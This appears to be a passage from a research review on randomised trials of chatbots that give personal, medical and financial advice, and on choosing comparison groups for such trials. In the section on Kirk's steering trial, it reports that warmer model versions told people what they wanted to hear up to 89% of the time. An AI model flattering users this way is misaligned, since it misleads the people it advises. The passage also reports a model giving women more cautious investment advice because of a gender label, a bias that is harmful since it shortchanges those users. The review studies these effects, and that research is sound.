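| Followed advice against did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Luettgau and colleagues report a difference of −0.09 in well-being between people who discussed a personal problem with an AI and people who discussed hobbies. They say that personal advice from AI temporarily reduced well-being, but the difference does not mean that people felt worse after discussing a problem than before. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute it to a temporary lift from talking about hobbies.

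Two to three weeks later, the gap had disappeared. The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny lasting advantage (0.04) for discussing a problem. The averages don't seem to mask serious harm to a minority either, since about 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, whatever they had discussed.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but part of this difference, and most of it in the hobby group, was already there just after the conversation, before anyone had had time to follow the advice. Following the advice therefore cannot explain the whole difference. People who were already feeling better, or who like to give positive answers, may have been more likely to say later that they had followed the advice.

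### What the hobby group cannot separate

The hobby group differed from the others in both what its members wrote about and what the model did. In the hobby group, the model was instructed only to discuss the chosen topic. In the problem groups, it was instructed to help people work through their difficulties, and some instructions described it as an expert in therapeutic skills. Its replies in the problem groups were also about 102 words longer on average.

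The immediate difference of −0.09 therefore has several possible explanations. For example, writing about a problem might have lowered well-being by 0.30 compared with writing about a hobby, while the model's help raised it by 0.21. Or writing about a problem might have lowered well-being by only 0.09, and the model's help might have had no effect.

The first case is plausible, because people usually feel worse just after writing about something painful. A group that wrote about a problem for 20 minutes without getting replies would have helped distinguish the two cases.

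The result after two to three weeks is also ambiguous. Since everyone talked to an AI, we can't tell whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped. The hobby group had also answered the 16 questions about health, careers or relationships, so its members had probably thought about their problems a little before talking about their hobbies.

The trial does support a narrower conclusion, that someone who talks to GPT-4o for 20 minutes could expect to feel about the same a few weeks later whether they discuss a problem or a hobby.

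### Changing what the model knows

We can learn more about the model's contribution by comparing the eight problem groups, because everyone in them discussed a problem of their own. Personalisation is the least confounded of the three factors, because it made replies less than two words longer on average and did not change how often the model gave advice. The main difference was that the model could fit its replies to the person.

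Personalisation raised the share of people who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), about a third of the average effect of expressive writing. This is some evidence that better-fitting replies can help, but it needs confirmation because the lower end of the interval is close to zero and the researchers tested several factors at two points in time.

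Even here, some of the benefit may come from the user's own writing. A model with the information that someone has three children and works nights can ask better questions, which may lead that person to write something more useful. The 0.05 includes any benefit from that writing.

The instruction to give specific steps seems a more direct test of advice, and it had no clear effect on well-being or on how many people followed the advice. This doesn't show that advice has no value, because the instruction changed the frequency of advice only slightly, since GPT-4o gave plenty anyway. It also changed the model's role. GPT-4o was told to act like a good friend when it could give any kind of advice, and like a counsellor, therapist or doctor when it was told to give specific steps.

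*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, controlled the user's side more closely by assigning the topics. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing assigned relationship topics, such as setting boundaries, with a model. One group's model had no personal information. Another group's had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third group's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

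How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. However, the type of personalisation somewhat affected what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. So even when researchers assign the topics and change only the information the model has, they may also change what users write. The study focused on how people relate to AI and its advice, so it provides little evidence about whether personalisation helped with their problems.

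### Four weeks of assigned topics

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied the user's side of the conversation over a longer period. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, in a 3×3 design that crossed three types of topic with three ways of talking.

One third of participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The rest could talk about anything. Within each group, some people typed, some spoke to a version of the AI with a neutral voice, and some spoke to one with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

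At the end of the study, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topics, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These results are far from settled, partly because they come from the March 2025 version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised. The analysis also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day. This has the same flaw as adjusting for word count, because time spent depended partly on the topic. People who could choose their own topics averaged 6.0 minutes a day, compared with 5.1 for those with personal topics and 4.9 for those with impersonal ones.

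Even a reliable difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. People in the personal group wrote about themselves, but they were also given a new subject every day. The comparison group chose its own subjects, which could include personal matters. ChatGPT's replies would also have varied with the topic. Because everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether using one contributed to the small overall fall in loneliness during the study. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

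Comparing typing with speaking does not isolate the effect of the user's own words either, because the two voice versions had their own instructions, which changed what the model said as well as how it sounded. By an automated count, 47% of the model's messages were empathetic in the text version, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke.

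The two voice versions are easier to compare with each other because both groups spoke aloud. People disclosed more information and more of their thoughts to the engaging voice, but expressed about as much feeling to both. This suggests that a model's manner can lead users to disclose more without making them more emotional.

### Warmer and colder versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial with the most precise change to the model's side of the conversation. The trial used versions of one model that differed in how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user, while the colder ones were formal and behaved like tools.

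Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to create the different versions, rather than written instructions, because users can often override instructions by asking a chatbot to talk differently. To process text, a language model turns it into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when they add it to the model's own numbers and less likely when they subtract it. They used five strength settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

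In a test with simulated users who asked the model to change its style, steered versions shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults. They talked to their version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy. Half had a model with a memory of their earlier conversations.

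| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model (0–100) | 10.3 points higher |
| How helpful the model was (0–100) | No clear difference (0.2 points higher) |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 percentage points better |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05) |
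| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations better, −0.02 to 0.10) |

The emotional health score combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score combined loneliness and contact with other people. The emotional health result is much stronger evidence of no difference than the earlier comparisons of chatbots, which had margins of error of at least 0.3 standard deviations, because its interval rules out any average benefit of warmth larger than 0.05.

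The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people came to like the colder versions better. The mood benefit of the warmer versions also shrank. Yet people who used them were sadder when each week's conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

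This fits the experiments with human listeners, in which sympathy made people feel closer to a friend without helping them recover. It suggests that a warm manner contributes little to lasting benefit, at least for the general public, though people in distress might respond differently.

The colder versions also answered questions and gave advice, and people found them just as helpful, so the trial does not show that the replies as a whole had no effect. Steering also changed more than the model's tone. In separate tests, the steered model gave the answers people wanted to hear 37% of the time at a very cold setting and 89% at a very warm one, although both settings were more extreme than those in the trial. If flattery does harm and warmth does good, their effects could have partly cancelled out.

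The warmer versions also changed the user's side slightly, making people more comfortable sharing personal information by about 2.5 points out of 100.

The memory feature in Kirk's trial had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. This weakens the evidence for the small benefit of personalisation that Luettgau and colleagues found, although the two trials tested different kinds of personal information. In Kirk's trial the model built up its knowledge from earlier conversations, while in Luettgau's it received a set of facts at the start.

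### Do personal topics help?

Kirk's comparison of topics is a second test of whether people benefit from discussing personal matters with an AI. After four weeks, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11).

The emotional conversations may not have done any harm. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk to the AI once and return a month later. People who had discussed emotional topics for four weeks were doing about as well as this group, while those who had discussed policy for four weeks were doing slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

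People writing alone benefited more from emotional topics than from neutral ones, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. Conversations with AI have not shown the same advantage. Kirk's and Luettgau's intervals both exclude a lasting benefit of 0.15 from discussing something personal.

One explanation is that the people in these trials were mostly well and discussed everyday concerns, while expressive writing is usually about the most upsetting events of a person's life. Expressive writing also hardly reduced depressive symptoms in Reinhold and colleagues' review of healthy adults. Alternatively, the AI's replies may have interrupted the sustained reflection that makes writing useful. Talking to the AI about hobbies or policy may also have been good for people, which would make a benefit over that comparison harder to detect.

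The model's behaviour also differed between topics in Kirk's trial. In the policy conversations, it argued in favour of a proposal, so people had a debate instead of a supportive chat. Someone who spends four weeks defending their opinions may benefit from the mental exercise or simply enjoy it. We therefore can't use the difference of 0.06 to isolate the effect of writing about emotions.

### Questions or ready-made sentences

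An AI can help people put something into words by asking them questions or by supplying the words. *Supporting Without Taking Over*, a 2026 study from Purdue University, randomly assigned people to one kind of help or the other while they wrote about gratitude for at least 15 minutes. Half wrote a letter to someone they appreciated, and the rest reflected on the good things in their lives. GPT-4o provided both kinds of help.

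In the question version, the AI showed an open-ended question beside the text when the writer stopped typing for 20 seconds or asked for help. It might ask how a friendship had influenced the writer's enjoyment of a hobby, but it added nothing to the text itself. In the co-writing version, when the writer paused for about one second, the AI suggested how to continue the sentence. After the opening of a letter, it might suggest "thank you for always being there for me", which the writer could insert by pressing a key.

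The final sample was 401 people, 202 with co-writing and 199 with questions, after the researchers excluded 89 others who submitted no text. If one kind of help made more people give up, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, gratitude and feeling morally uplifted | Rose with both kinds of help, with no clear difference |
| Balance of positive over negative feelings (−24 to 24) | Rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points with co-writing; did not improve with questions |
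| Ease of use | Higher with co-writing |
| Whether the text belonged more to the writer or the AI | More to the writer with questions |
| Depth of personal disclosure in the text | No clear difference |

Co-writing may therefore have a small advantage for how people feel straight afterwards. But the researchers tested several measures without correcting for multiple tests and did not follow people up, so this advantage could be due to chance or disappear by the next day. People who had received questions attributed more of the text to themselves on a sliding scale between "me" and "AI", but there was no difference on a separate questionnaire about ownership.

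The researchers had another language model score the final texts for disclosure, and in the co-writing group these texts included sentences the AI had written. A moving line about someone's mother would count as disclosure even if the writer had only pressed a key to accept it. Most texts also scored close to the maximum of 3, which left little room for a difference to appear. The similar levels of disclosure therefore may not mean that people revealed as much about themselves in their own words with either kind of help.

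In their comments, 12% of people given questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those given co-writing. We would expect this difference if questions work by elicitation. The questions did not lead to better well-being scores, perhaps because many people hardly used them. About 15% said they did not need the help or barely used it, and 16% said it was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared.

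The two kinds of help differed in more than whether the AI supplied wording. The suggestions appeared much sooner than the questions, and inside the text instead of beside it. People in the co-writing group could also ask for general guidance, such as a reminder to include specific memories, which is closer to elicitation than to ready-made wording. Since nobody wrote without AI, the study can't show whether either kind of help was better than none.

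People in the co-writing group accepted only about 15% of the suggestions they responded to. Those who accepted more felt less ownership of the text, but their well-being did not clearly improve more. One person rarely used the suggested text but said it "spurred my thought process". For people like this, the AI's wording prompted them to find their own words, much as a question would.

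## Advice that can be checked against a right answer

Some questions that people ask AI have better and worse answers, such as whether a headache needs an ambulance or how much to save for retirement. For these, researchers can check whether a conversation improves people's decisions as well as their mood. They can't do this for the New Year quarrel, because nobody can mark the woman's handling of it right or wrong.

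How well users describe their problem matters in a second way here, because the description is also the model's input. A user who leaves out an important symptom may get poor advice from a model that would have answered correctly with all the facts.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups each had help from a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

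Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

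When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with models did, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At those odds, if a third of the people with models named one, nearly half of the control group did.

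The control group could search the web, so it was not a writing-only control. The trial shows how these chatbots compared with people's usual sources, but not whether describing symptoms by itself helps people think about them.

### Where the right answer got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
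|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop, about 26 points on average, came between the doctors' text and the conversation. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

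Small differences in wording may also have mattered. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The models caused part of the drop. They sometimes gave too much weight to an unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", or added wrong suggestions after a right one. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, whereas the researchers had asked the models directly for the relevant conditions.

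The second drop, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the user's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Better descriptions alone might not have been enough. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user ended up naming one in at most about half of the conversations. At that rate, perfect descriptions from every user would have raised the share of right answers only to about 48%, roughly the control group's level.

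The trial may make describing a problem look easier than it is, because doctors had already put the symptoms into words, while a real patient has to notice them first. But a real patient also has more at stake and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover.

Evaluators cannot avoid these difficulties by having a language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results on each scenario were also unrelated to real people's results.

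### Questions before advice

Doctors interview patients rather than relying on them to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and an interview agreed with the final one.

Bean's trial used models from 2024, but Hua and colleagues found that newer models still often gave advice before they had the facts. In July 2026, Hua's team tested three models on four scripted patients who began with vague messages. One patient reported vomiting, perhaps from food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In nine of the 12 patient-model pairings, the first reply contained advice on home care.

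The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction to ask about the most urgent matters first. This time, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The instruction was more reliable at getting the models to ask questions before giving advice than at getting them to ask the right questions. The patients followed scripts, so we don't know how well real people would have answered.

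Patients can mention every symptom and still mislead a model by understating or exaggerating them. *BayesBench* (2026) varied how patients reported their symptoms and found that models did not reliably adjust for the differences. Several models did better when the question included a profile of the patient's reporting style, inferred from the conversation.

### Ordinary and expert questions about money

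In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary people's prompts with one designed by economists. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot, then ask it how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. In a typical example from Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, someone asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

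The researchers simulated people who ask GPT-5.2 for financial advice every year from age 22 to 89 and follow it exactly. For each year, they took a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any personal figures with the simulated person's own. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The researchers compared the results with life cycle theory, which economists use to work out how people should spread their spending and investment risk over a lifetime.

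Advice from ordinary prompts was closer to the theory than people's actual behaviour was. Virtually everyone in the simulation had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. But GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. It also advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending by about half, even when they had plenty of savings.

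In their "academic" prompt, the economists included all the relevant figures and assumptions about investment returns, taxes and pensions, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues found that this prompt cut the share of recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10% from 30.7% to 14.6%. The share of retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of savings, which are too cautious according to the theory, fell from 98.1% to 8.8%. Advice after a job loss improved too. But with either prompt, the model didn't rebalance people's investments when price changes altered the mix.

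When the researchers added all the figures to the ordinary people's prompts, the advice stayed much the same. They therefore credit most of the improvement to the content and framing of the academic prompt, rather than to figures missing from the ordinary ones.

That prompt also named the theory used to judge the advice. Some of the improvement may have come from telling the model which theory to apply, and a user who only described their situation more carefully would not get that benefit.

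### Changing the prompt or the model

Researchers can use the same approach to study responsibility for advice more generally. If they change only the prompt or only the model, any consistent difference in the advice comes from whichever one they changed.

Choukhmane and colleagues summarised each set of advice by estimating the discount factor of a person who would choose to live by it. The discount factor is the weight someone gives to next year's spending compared with this year's. A value above 1 means the person cares more about next year's spending than this year's, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

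| Prompts | Model | Estimated discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 |
| Ordinary | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 |
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 |
| Academic | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-5.2's estimate by 0.044, while changing the model moved it by 0.020 or 0.002. These figures don't show that prompts generally matter more than models, because the academic prompt was very different from the ordinary ones, whereas the three models were fairly similar. A much weaker model would probably have made a bigger difference. The prompt and the model could also interact, for instance if a better model needs less guidance. To find out, researchers would have to try the academic prompt on the other models.

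A second comparison separates the model's contribution from the user's more cleanly. GPT-5.2 recommended that women hold less of their savings in stocks than men. The researchers randomly added a gender label, such as "I am a man", to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. When men's and women's prompts had the same label, about two thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified stock funds remained, so that part came from what people had written. The other third came from the model, which recommended more stocks when the same prompt had a man's label.

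Developers may be able to fix even the differences in advice that come from users' prompts. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their finances in their prompts and got less personal advice. A chatbot could ask for the missing details, but the researchers used single prompts with no follow-up questions. A study like this therefore counts the model's failure to ask as an effect of the user's prompt.

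Models sometimes do better with a user's ordinary message than with an expert's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models judged how urgently patients needed care. The models scored an average of 63.6% with an exam-style format and 70.1% with messages like those a patient would send.

### Experts who rate the advice

Another way to judge advice is to ask experts to rate it. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters, who worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources and counselling, did not know where each reply came from. The researchers call them experts but admit that they may not technically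 be.

The raters preferred both models' replies over the Reddit comments, including when they considered long-term benefit. They rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on most qualities, such as clarity and likely effectiveness.

This design works well for comparing the content of replies, because all four answered the same post. But it leaves out any benefit that people got from writing their posts when asking for help. Those people took no part in the study, so it also can't show whether they would have understood, followed or benefited from the advice. In Bean's trial, many people failed to use a correct suggestion they had been given. Following advice may not be enough either. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem, but weeks later they were no better off than people who had discussed a hobby.

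The posts were also unusually good input, because the researchers drew them from the forum's most popular requests, whose writers had explained themselves well enough for strangers to give substantial answers. The models might have done worse with the vague opening messages that Hua's team used.

Presentation probably also affected the ratings. In a second study with 25 of the posts, the GPT-4o replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113. When a language model revised the Reddit comments while keeping their main message, raters ranked them best overall, ahead of revised GPT-4o replies. The revised comments averaged 317 words, so raters may have rewarded thoroughness or polish more than better ideas.

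Experts and users can also want different things. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to medical questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that doctors found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. An expert might therefore give the highest rating to an answer that a patient cannot use.

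### Explaining the problem first

People who write a full account of their symptoms before asking for help might give the model a better description, and they might notice a danger sign themselves. But there appears to be no published experiment that checks people's decisions against a right answer after they explain their own problem in writing, either before getting AI advice or instead of it. The trials that compared AI with writing, such as the one with Amanda, measured feelings and relationships.

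The closest experiments study other tasks and vary the point at which people get AI help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote an essay with either early or late access to a language model. Late access helped little when time was short, but with enough time, people who had worked alone first could use the model to check and strengthen their thinking.

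*Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who used a model before coming up with their own ideas with people who used it afterwards. Those who thought for themselves first had ideas less like the model's and felt more confident in their creativity. This suggests that an early reply can replace some of the user's own thinking, although more original ideas are not the same as better decisions.

Other researchers have asked people to write after they receive advice. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned some students to justify in writing each decision to accept or reject an AI's suggestion about their work. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Justifying their decisions could help people judge advice, the second difficulty in Bean's trial, but it could not improve the description the AI worked from.

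*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers before and after each piece of help. The 27 participants chose an answer to a visual puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't show whether that helped them make better use of the AI.

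## Designing the comparison conditions

Researchers have to decide what they most want to know about a chatbot before they choose a comparison group, because they can't answer every question with a single group.

The US National Institutes of Health convened an expert panel on how to make this choice. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, recommend choosing the comparison group that best serves a trial's main purpose before dealing with obstacles and limitations. A waitlist can show whether a treatment works, and usual care can show whether it is better than the care people would otherwise get. To find out how or why a treatment works, researchers need a comparison group that gets nearly the same treatment without the ingredient in question.

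The panel doubts that researchers can build a comparison group that gets the same attention without the treatment itself for most complex treatments. In one trial of CBT for recurrent depression, the comparison group had educational sessions meant to provide the same attention. But those sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and only 73% of that group completed at least 12 of them, compared with 87% of the CBT group.

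Single components are easier to isolate in a chatbot than in therapy. Researchers can run the same model in the same window with one instruction changed, and it will be just as fast and fluent in both groups. This avoids a problem that *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mohr, Spring and colleagues, 2009) describes in therapy trials, where therapists are likely to deliver a treatment they believe in with more skill and enthusiasm. Developers still favor their own assistant, though, and may spend a year refining it but only an afternoon writing the comparison chatbot's instructions.

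*Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* (2017) proposes that the choice of comparison should also depend on the risk to patients and the treatment's stage of development. Mohr and colleagues explain that a weak comparison such as a waitlist can be acceptable in small early trials, because the main danger at that stage is abandoning a useful treatment. In large later trials, the main danger is adopting a useless one.

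Chatbots don't fit this sequence well, because companies often release them before anyone has run a trial. Once many people are using a chatbot, even a first trial can do a lot of harm if its result is misleadingly good. Strict comparisons should therefore come earlier for chatbots than for a new therapy.

### Seven possible groups

The seven groups in this table are a proposal, not an established standard, though most have precedents. The full assistant is the chatbot as users normally get it.

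| Group | What it has in common with the full assistant | What the full assistant's advantage over it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | Passage of time, repeated questionnaires | The combined effect of writing, questions, replies and expectancy | The AI gets credit for the user's writing, and waiting may discourage people |
| Free writing | The above, plus writing about the same problem | The effect of questions, replies and expectancy | The AI gets credit for structure that a printed list could provide |
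| Guided writing, with the same opening prompt and fixed follow-up questions | The above, plus a sensible structure | The effect of tailored questions, model content and expectancy | Good fixed questions can contain advice in disguise |
| Question-only chatbot | Writing, tailored questions and the belief that an AI is responding | The effect of model content | Questions can hint at interpretations, and a refusal to give advice can annoy people |
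| Yoked replies | Writing, and reading AI replies of similar length and quality | The effect of a reply that fits the user's own account | A badly fitting reply can upset people, while general advice may still help |
| Advice from an intake form | Model content about the user's own problem | The effect of having a conversation | Filling in the form is also articulation, and a short form may lead to poor advice |
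| Full assistant | Everything | Not applicable | Its users' improvement means little without a comparison |

Free writing and guided writing look similar, but they control for different things. Free writing resembles what people might do with a notebook. Guided writing adds structure, as a worksheet does, so its advantage over free writing shows what that structure contributes. A trial whose only writing condition is free writing cannot show whether an AI was needed to provide the structure.

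With an intake form, users describe their problem once, and the model gives them a page of advice to read without replying. This is close to the reply-only condition in the earlier four-way comparison, but users still do some writing. Tick-box questions would reduce the writing but also give the model less information. If the woman who quarrelled about New Year ticked "disagreement about family", the model could not infer that her partner felt outnumbered.

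### Building a question-only chatbot

The experiment closest to this part of the design is *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), which concerns personal goals rather than problems. It randomly assigned 543 people in Britain to one of five chatbots. Each person set a goal, such as running a marathon, and planned an action towards it.

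The simplest chatbot worked like a form. It explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, and accepted whatever people typed. Another led people through a fixed series of steps. The remaining three used GPT-4o within the same steps. One offered personalised examples, one asked clarifying questions when an answer lacked something, and one did both. The chatbot that only asked clarifying questions was instructed not to give examples or suggestions.

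Two raters scored how specific each goal was and how well each plan linked an action to a time, place or other cue.

| Chatbot | Specificity of goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment to goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 |
| Fixed steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| Fixed steps and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 |
| Fixed steps and clarifying questions | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 |
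| All of these | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 |

Fixed steps raised the quality of plans by 1.26 points, and clarifying questions raised it by another 1.18. Adding suggestions to the questions made no difference to plans. This suggests that an AI can help people produce better plans without supplying any ideas.

However, the raters looked for the same details that the chatbot had required people to provide before it would move on. People did not become more committed to their goals, and Schimpf and colleagues did not follow up to see whether they acted on them. The clarifying questions also conveyed some content, because pointing out that a goal lacks a date tells the user that good goals have dates.

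*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections for Increasing Readiness to Quit* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested a purer version on smokers who were unsure about quitting. The chatbot asked them five questions, including what they liked most about smoking, and thanked them for each answer. Three later versions also reflected people's answers back to them. After a week, confidence about quitting had risen by 1.0 point on an 11-point scale with the question-only version and by 1.2 to 1.3 points with the others.

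Brown and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit seen so far can come from questions alone. But they tested the chatbot versions one after another on separate groups of volunteers, without random assignment. They also had no untreated group, so the full one-point improvement could have come from the passage of time or from answering the same questionnaire again. A question-only chatbot is therefore much more informative in a trial that also has an assessment-only group.

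Mohr and colleagues note that researchers often define control treatments by what therapists must not do, and assume that therapists will be warm and attentive without being told to. The instructions for a question-only chatbot could have the same gap. They should forbid advice, but also tell the chatbot to ask one question at a time, use the person's own words and explore what they have not yet covered. They should also give it a polite reply to requests for advice, such as asking which options the person has already considered.

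Researchers need to read a random sample of the comparison chatbot's messages. If many of its questions hint at interpretations, the full assistant's advantage over it will underestimate the effect of the content the AI contributes.

### Replies meant for someone else

A yoked reply tests whether it matters that an answer fits its reader. Freedland and colleagues mention a similar control for biofeedback, a treatment in which people watch measurements of their own bodies. The sham version gives false feedback, but its equipment and procedure are so similar to the real treatment's that most participants can't tell which one they are getting.

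Suppose the woman writes about New Year and receives a reply meant for a man who argued with his wife about spending Christmas with her parents. A suggestion to agree on alternate years would suit her, but a remark about his brother-in-law's drinking would not. Researchers could match people by type of problem and remove such details, but the better the match, the more a yoked reply resembles one written for the recipient. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of closely tailored advice over roughly tailored advice, rather than over no advice.

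Yoking, which gives each participant a reply written for someone else, works best with a single reply sent after the participant has finished writing. In a longer exchange, later replies would respond to things the participant never said, and the mismatch would soon become obvious. Researchers can ask participants in every group how well the reply fitted their situation. If many people in the yoked group found it baffling, the comparison mainly shows that people dislike replies that make no sense.

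### Matching time without forcing equal word counts

Matching the conditions on time is sensible, because 20 minutes with an assistant should not be compared with one minute of writing. Matching them on word count is riskier, because a chatbot can help by getting people to write more, and the comparison could miss that benefit.

Suppose people write 300 words in 20 minutes alone and 450 words in answer to a chatbot's questions. Each extra 100 words reduces distress by 0.1 points, and the chatbot's advice reduces it by another 0.2. The chatbot's advantage is then 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. If the researchers stop chatbot users at 300 words, the advantage falls to 0.2, which leaves out a real effect of the chatbot's questions: they lead people to write more. Making people who write alone continue to 450 words has the same result.

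The questions can still change what people write about, so matching on words removes some of elicitation and leaves an unknown amount behind.

Freedland and colleagues discuss a similar case, a comparison of a six-session treatment with a ten-session one. They argue that the amount of contact is part of each treatment, not a confounder, and that lengthening the shorter treatment would test something nobody offers. This argument applies when the aim is to choose between two treatments as they stand, but a large difference in time makes it harder to find out why an assistant works.

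A reasonable compromise is to offer every writing and chatbot group the same 20 minutes, let people stop early, and report the amount they wrote as a separate outcome. To test whether the amount of writing matters, researchers can randomly assign people to write for either 10 or 20 minutes.

### What participants expect

Participants know whether they are getting replies, so they can't be blinded to that difference. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* notes that trials with waitlists do not control for the expectation of benefit. Comparison groups who write without getting replies have a milder form of the same problem, because someone who hoped for an AI and was given only a text box may expect little from it.

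Researchers can at least hide which group interests them most by describing every group's program as a way to think through a disagreement. *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* explains that researchers in the Panoply trial assigned people to groups before asking for consent, partly so that the writing group would not feel it had missed the more exciting website. With that approach, different people may consent to different descriptions, a problem that researchers can avoid by giving everyone the same description.

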